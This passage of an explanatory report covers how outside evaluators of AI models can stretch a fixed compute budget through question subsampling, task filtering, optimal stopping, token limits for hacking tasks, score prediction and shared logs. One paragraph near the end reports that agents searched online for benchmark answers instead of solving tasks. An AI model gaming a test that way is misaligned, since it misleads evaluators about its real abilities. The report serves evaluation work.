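These positions conflict less if one party pays for tokens and another pays salaries. Developers could supply tokens for unreleased models, in amounts set by a regulator, and a fund or the state could pay the evaluators. Some evaluators could still buy ordinary access to check whether the public version behaves as the developer's reports describe. In Europe, the AI Office could start by publishing an example of an adequate compute budget, as the code already gives an example of adequate time.

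## How can testers learn more from a fixed budget?

Outside evaluators can drop 99% of the questions in question-and-answer benchmarks and still rank most models about correctly. The savings are much smaller when testing agents. Most cost-cutting methods also work by skipping hard tasks and rare successes, which matter most to someone looking for a dangerous ability.

### Asking fewer questions

HELM, a Stanford University benchmark, ranks language models using about 65,000 questions in 16 core areas, and testing one model can cost more than $10,000. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) found that using a tenth of the questions barely changed the ranking of 37 models. Dropping whole datasets changed it much more, so it is better to ask fewer questions from every dataset.

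Testers can also learn more by changing how they vary the prompts. HELM asks each question with three different prompts. With 3,000 requests, a tester could ask 1,000 questions three times each, or 3,000 questions once each with a randomly chosen prompt. The second plan covers more questions, and one study found that it needed less than half the computing to give equally reliable results.

The Flash-HELM procedure tests a model in stages. It starts with a sample size of 20, then moves to 50, 200, 1,000 and finally the full benchmark. After each stage it estimates the model's rank, and it stops if that rank is clearly too low for the exact position to matter. On seven models that weren't used to design it, the procedure gave ranks close to HELM's with up to 200 times less computing.

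Testers save the most on weak models, because a model near the top has to go through every stage. An outsider testing a developer's newest model would therefore save the least.

Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, reduced MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,000 questions, to 100. They used item response theory, a method from school and university testing. In its simplest form, it gives the chance that a model answers a question correctly as

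P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how strongly the question depends on that ability. Polo and colleagues estimated a and b from the answers of earlier models, grouped similar questions, and picked one from each group. If a question represents 3% of the benchmark, it counts for 3% of the estimated score.

The method's estimates were within about two percentage points of the full score on average. For a model that gets 70% right, 100 randomly chosen questions would give an average error of nearly four points. But the method requires every earlier model's result on every question, which a new benchmark doesn't have. Its estimates can also be off for a model whose strengths differ from those of earlier models, such as one trained for a single field.

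### Why agent tests shrink less

SWE-bench Verified Mini, a coding benchmark for agents, has only 50 tasks, so it can't be cut to a hundredth of its size. Agents' results on one task are also weakly correlated with their results on another. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports average correlations between 0.03 and 0.30, depending on the benchmark, where 1 would be a perfect match. Results also depend on the scaffold, so a set of tasks that represents the benchmark well for one agent may not do so for another.

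Ndzomga's method keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. If a share p of agents solve a task, the information it gives about their relative ability is proportional to p(1 − p). That product is 0.25 when half of the agents solve the task and about 0.05 when 5% do.

The filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven benchmarks, which cut the cost of a run by a factor of about 1.8 to 3.3. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* gives the range as 2 to 3.5. On the six benchmarks with cost data, the combined median cost per agent fell from about $720 to $280. These figures assume every task costs the same. The real saving may be larger, because the filter drops the hardest tasks and failed attempts tend to cost more.

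The rankings had an average correlation of 0.94 with the full benchmark, and 0.87 in the worst case. Random subsets of the same size did nearly as well on some benchmarks, but an unlucky draw could lower the correlation to 0.54. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) also describes random selection as often effective but unstable.

The filter needs full-benchmark results from five to ten agents to work, and from about 15 to give stable results. It failed on SciCode, a science-coding benchmark, where only four of the 65 tasks were in the middle range. A large jump in agents' ability can also make the chosen tasks too easy.

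### Why a ranking doesn't show a model's limit

The predicted scores were much less reliable than the rankings. When Ndzomga used selected tasks to predict full-benchmark scores, the best methods explained 90% of the variation between agents under the easiest conditions but only 65% for agents with an unfamiliar scaffold. On Online Mind2Web, predictions for unfamiliar scaffolds were less accurate than giving every agent the average score. Ndzomga says the filter is unsuitable for claims about absolute ability.

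Suppose a benchmark has 50 tasks, including 21 in the middle range and five that no agent has solved. A new model solves 19 of the 21, which puts it first, and it could also solve three of the five. The filtered test would rank the model correctly but leave out those three tasks. If one of them is breaking into a well-defended network, the tester would save money but miss the most important result.

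Ndzomga argues that the hardest tasks add noise instead of information. That is true for ranking agents, since a task they all fail doesn't show which is better. A safety tester could use the filter for routine comparisons and spend the savings on repeated attempts at the tasks it leaves out.

### Stopping when a result is settled

Most test plans fix the number of attempts in advance. Suppose a tester has 40 attempts for two hacking tasks and plans 20 for each. The model solves task A every time and task B 5% of the time. The table shows how the tester's chance of discovering that the model can solve B depends on when they stop running A.

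| Plan | Attempts at A | Attempts at B | Chance of at least one success at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 20 | 20 | 64% |
| Stop A after 10 successes in a row | 10 | 30 | 79% |
| Stop A after the first success | 1 | 39 | 86% |

One success is enough to show that the model can do A, provided the transcript confirms that it solved the task rather than exploiting a fault in the scoring. Extra attempts have some value if the tester wants to know how reliably the model does A. Ten successes out of ten show with 95% confidence that the success rate is above 74%, and 20 out of 20 raise that lower bound to 86%.

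AISI has released a free program called optstop that makes such decisions during a test. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, explains how it works. As results come in, optstop calculates a credible interval, a range that should contain the true success rate with 97% probability. It stops when

upper end − lower end < δ

where δ is the precision the tester wants. With δ at 0.05, the estimate is good to within about 2.5 percentage points either way. It can also stop if the interval has almost ceased to narrow. It applies these rules both to repeated attempts at one task and to the average over a group of tasks, each with its own δ.

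Pilditch tried optstop in nine settings, combining three kinds of scoring with low, medium and high scores. The tests were MATH, GPQA Diamond, MMLU and WritingBench, and nearly every setting had 200 questions with ten runs each, or 2,000 runs. Pilditch completed all the runs while the program recorded when it would have stopped. Stopping at those points would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs and changed the scores by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most.

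Part of that saving came from the fixed plan having more runs than it needed. In the pass/fail settings, a fixed plan with as few runs as optstop used would have been off by at most 1.7 points. But a tester doesn't know beforehand how many runs will be enough.

None of the nine settings involved agents, and typical agent tests have fewer attempts to cut. If every attempt had a 50% chance of success, reaching a δ of 0.05 would take about 1,900 attempts. Five attempts at each of AISI's 71 hacking tasks make only 355, enough for a precision of about six points either way. The precision rule would therefore save nothing unless the tester accepted a looser target. AISI's *Optimal stopping* notes that smaller plans may save fewer runs, but that each run saved is worth more when runs are expensive. Skipping 20 attempts at $145 each would save $2,900.

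Early stopping can also miss rare successes. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with δ, so it runs for longer. In a simulation with a true rate of 0.65%, optstop stopped after 120 runs without this safeguard and estimated the rate at 2.7%. With the safeguard, it stopped after 910 runs and estimated 0.8%. But the simulation applied the safeguard to any rate below 10%. At the default threshold of 1%, an early estimate of 2.7% might not trigger it, and an attack that works one time in 20 would not trigger it either.

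If neither rule applies, optstop stops at the end of the plan. To spend the savings on uncertain tasks, the tester has to plan extra attempts at them from the start.

Small teams can also use a pilot to decide how often to repeat a test. A group that wrote 105 university-level maths problems in Spanish found that rankings from a single run were unstable. Averaging two runs removed most of the changes in rank, and a third added little. *Our Experience Running Independent Evaluations on LLMs* reports that the project spent $290 on computing and $1,750 on creating the problems. It warns that other tests may need a different number of runs.

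### Choosing a token budget

Testers also have to decide how long each attempt may last. Irregular's cost per success can guide this choice, since it falls and then rises as the budget per attempt grows. This invented example shows 100 attempts at a set of hacking tasks under each of several spending limits per attempt. Successful attempts end early, so total spending is slightly less than 100 times the limit.

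| Limit per attempt | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success | Cost of each additional success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1 | $100 | $100 | – |
| $3 | 10 | $290 | $29 | $21 |
| $10 | 25 | $860 | $34 | $38 |
| $30 | 40 | $2,210 | $55 | $90 |
| $100 | 50 | $6,010 | $120 | $380 |

The average cost per success falls as long as each additional success costs less than the average so far. Raising the limit from $1 to $3 adds nine successes at $21 each, well below the $100 average at the $1 limit, but raising it from $3 to $10 adds 15 at $38 each, above the $29 average at the $3 limit.

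The lowest point of this curve is at $3, where the model succeeds 10% of the time, compared with 50% at $100. AISI suggests that finding the lowest point "can maximise capability estimation without overspending", but that is too optimistic if the aim is to find the model's limit.

The limit with the lowest cost per success yields the most successes for the money, which is useful to a company that wants to automate a task. But a criminal who expects to earn $10,000 from each break-in would pay $380 for one more, so a safety tester should set the limit by what a success would be worth to an attacker. Cost per success gives no guidance on a task the model has never solved, because there are no successes to divide by.

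Testers can fill in all five rows of the table from one set of attempts with a $100 limit, though METR warns that agents may plan differently for a smaller budget. A tester who can't afford that limit for every task could use it on a small sample first.

### Predicting expensive results from cheap ones

A tester who can afford only short attempts might try to predict what longer ones would show. In March 2026, AISI wrote that the field may need methods for this, such as extending the curves it had measured. The roughly constant gain per doubling of the token budget suggests this forecast:

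s(x) ≈ s(x₀) + g × log₂(x/x₀)

Here s(x₀) is the success rate at the largest budget the tester can afford, and g is the gain per doubling.

Suppose two of 20 attempts succeed within 1 million tokens and four within 4 million. The success rate has risen from 10% to 20% over two doublings, so g is five percentage points. The forecast for 64 million tokens, another four doublings, is 40%. If three attempts had succeeded within 4 million tokens instead of four, the forecast would be 25%.

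More attempts would reduce that error, but the curve can also change shape at larger budgets. Some models level off, and a straight-line forecast can't predict when. Some tasks also need a minimum number of tokens before any attempt succeeds. No model completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would see no successes and forecast none at larger budgets. Short attempts may also end before the agent has to summarise its history, so the tester can't learn how well it would work afterwards.

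Methods for predicting the results of many attempts from a few, such as those of Kazdan and colleagues, are more developed, but they are still weak on tasks where no attempt has succeeded yet.

Testers can also predict a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. They found that two numbers per model captured most of the differences between models. Their program, BenchPress, estimates those two numbers from the scores a model already has, then combines them with two numbers for each benchmark to predict the missing scores.

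The median error was 3.9 points with five well-chosen benchmarks and 4.6 with five cheaper ones. In a stricter test on 27 models, the program used only data from before each model's release, and the median error was 4.8 points. With errors that large, testers often can't tell two leading models apart.

The public scores also come from tests that used different prompts, effort settings and scaffolds, and developers ran many of these tests. A predicted score therefore reflects a mixture of budgets that nobody can reconstruct. BenchPress also helps least with abilities that earlier models lacked, because it has no examples to learn from. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that running a benchmark can still reveal where a model fails or whether the questions were in its training data. A tester could use the predictions to choose which expensive tests to run first, then look closely at any result that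 differs greatly from its prediction.

### Sharing results

Several groups often pay for the same test. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* gives the example of a developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist who run some of the same models on some of the same benchmarks. If they publish only average scores, they can't build on each other's work.

Every Eval Ever, a project of the EvalEval Coalition research group, provides a common format for recording results. It specifies how to describe each test and includes software that checks the files and converts logs from widely used testing programs, including HELM and AISI's Inspect. Dozens of contributors have added results to a public collection on Hugging Face.

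The article claims, without giving a calculation, that using each expensive result just twice would save more than all methods of shrinking benchmarks combined. This can't be true for question-and-answer tests, where smaller benchmarks save up to 99% and using a result twice saves half. The claim is more plausible for agents, since sharing a result between two groups saves about as much as Ndzomga's filter. Groups can also combine the two methods. If two groups shared a $40,000 test and ran half the tasks, each would pay about $10,000.

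Detailed logs are more useful than scores. Kapoor and colleagues published all the logs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and found in them that agents had searched for the benchmark online instead of solving the task. In December 2025 the leaderboard's team removed one scaffold after finding in its logs that benchmark data had leaked into it. Ndzomga could study smaller benchmarks only because the leaderboard and Terminal-Bench publish each agent's result on each task. He asks the maintainers of other benchmarks to do the same in a single file with one row per agent and task.

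Shared answers could also make the next test cheaper. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) presents a method that uses earlier models' responses to predict scores, even if the models didn't all answer the same questions.

Sharing logs can't replace the first test of a new model. Publishing the logs of a hacking test could also help attackers, and later models might learn the test's answers from them. If everyone relies on the same logs, an error in them spreads to every study that uses them, so some groups still need to repeat expensive tests.

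### What a test report should state

Readers can judge a test's budget only if the testers describe it in their report. This table shows what a report might include for an invented test of GPT-6.2 Astra on 71 hacking tasks.

| Item | Example | What readers can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 5 at each task, 355 in total | Five failures at a task still allow a success rate of up to 45% |
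| Tokens | Limit of 50 million per attempt, cached input included; 30 million used on average | Whether the longest tasks had enough room |
| Effort setting | Maximum | Whether a higher setting might have done better |
| Cost | $20,900 at November 2026 list prices, paid with donated credits | How the budget compares with an attacker's, and who supported the test |
| Stopping rule | Fixed plan, no early stopping | Whether the rule could have biased the success rate |
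| Limits hit | 64 attempts ran out of tokens; 9 ended in rate-limit errors, and the testers repeated them | Whether the score might rise with a larger budget |

The rule for when to stop testing can bias the measured success rate. Suppose a model solves a task 5% of the time, and testers stop at the first success and report successes divided by attempts. Some testers will see a success on the first attempt and report 100%. The average over many such tests would be about 16%, about three times the true rate.

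A report should also state how many tasks the testers left out and how they chose them, since a score from the middle range isn't comparable with one from the full benchmark. Anyone who wants to repeat the test will need the scaffold, the prompts and the scoring program. The report should also name the tasks on which attempts ran out of tokens. If all 64 of those attempts were at the 13 longest tasks, the model's failures there are weak evidence of whether it could complete them.
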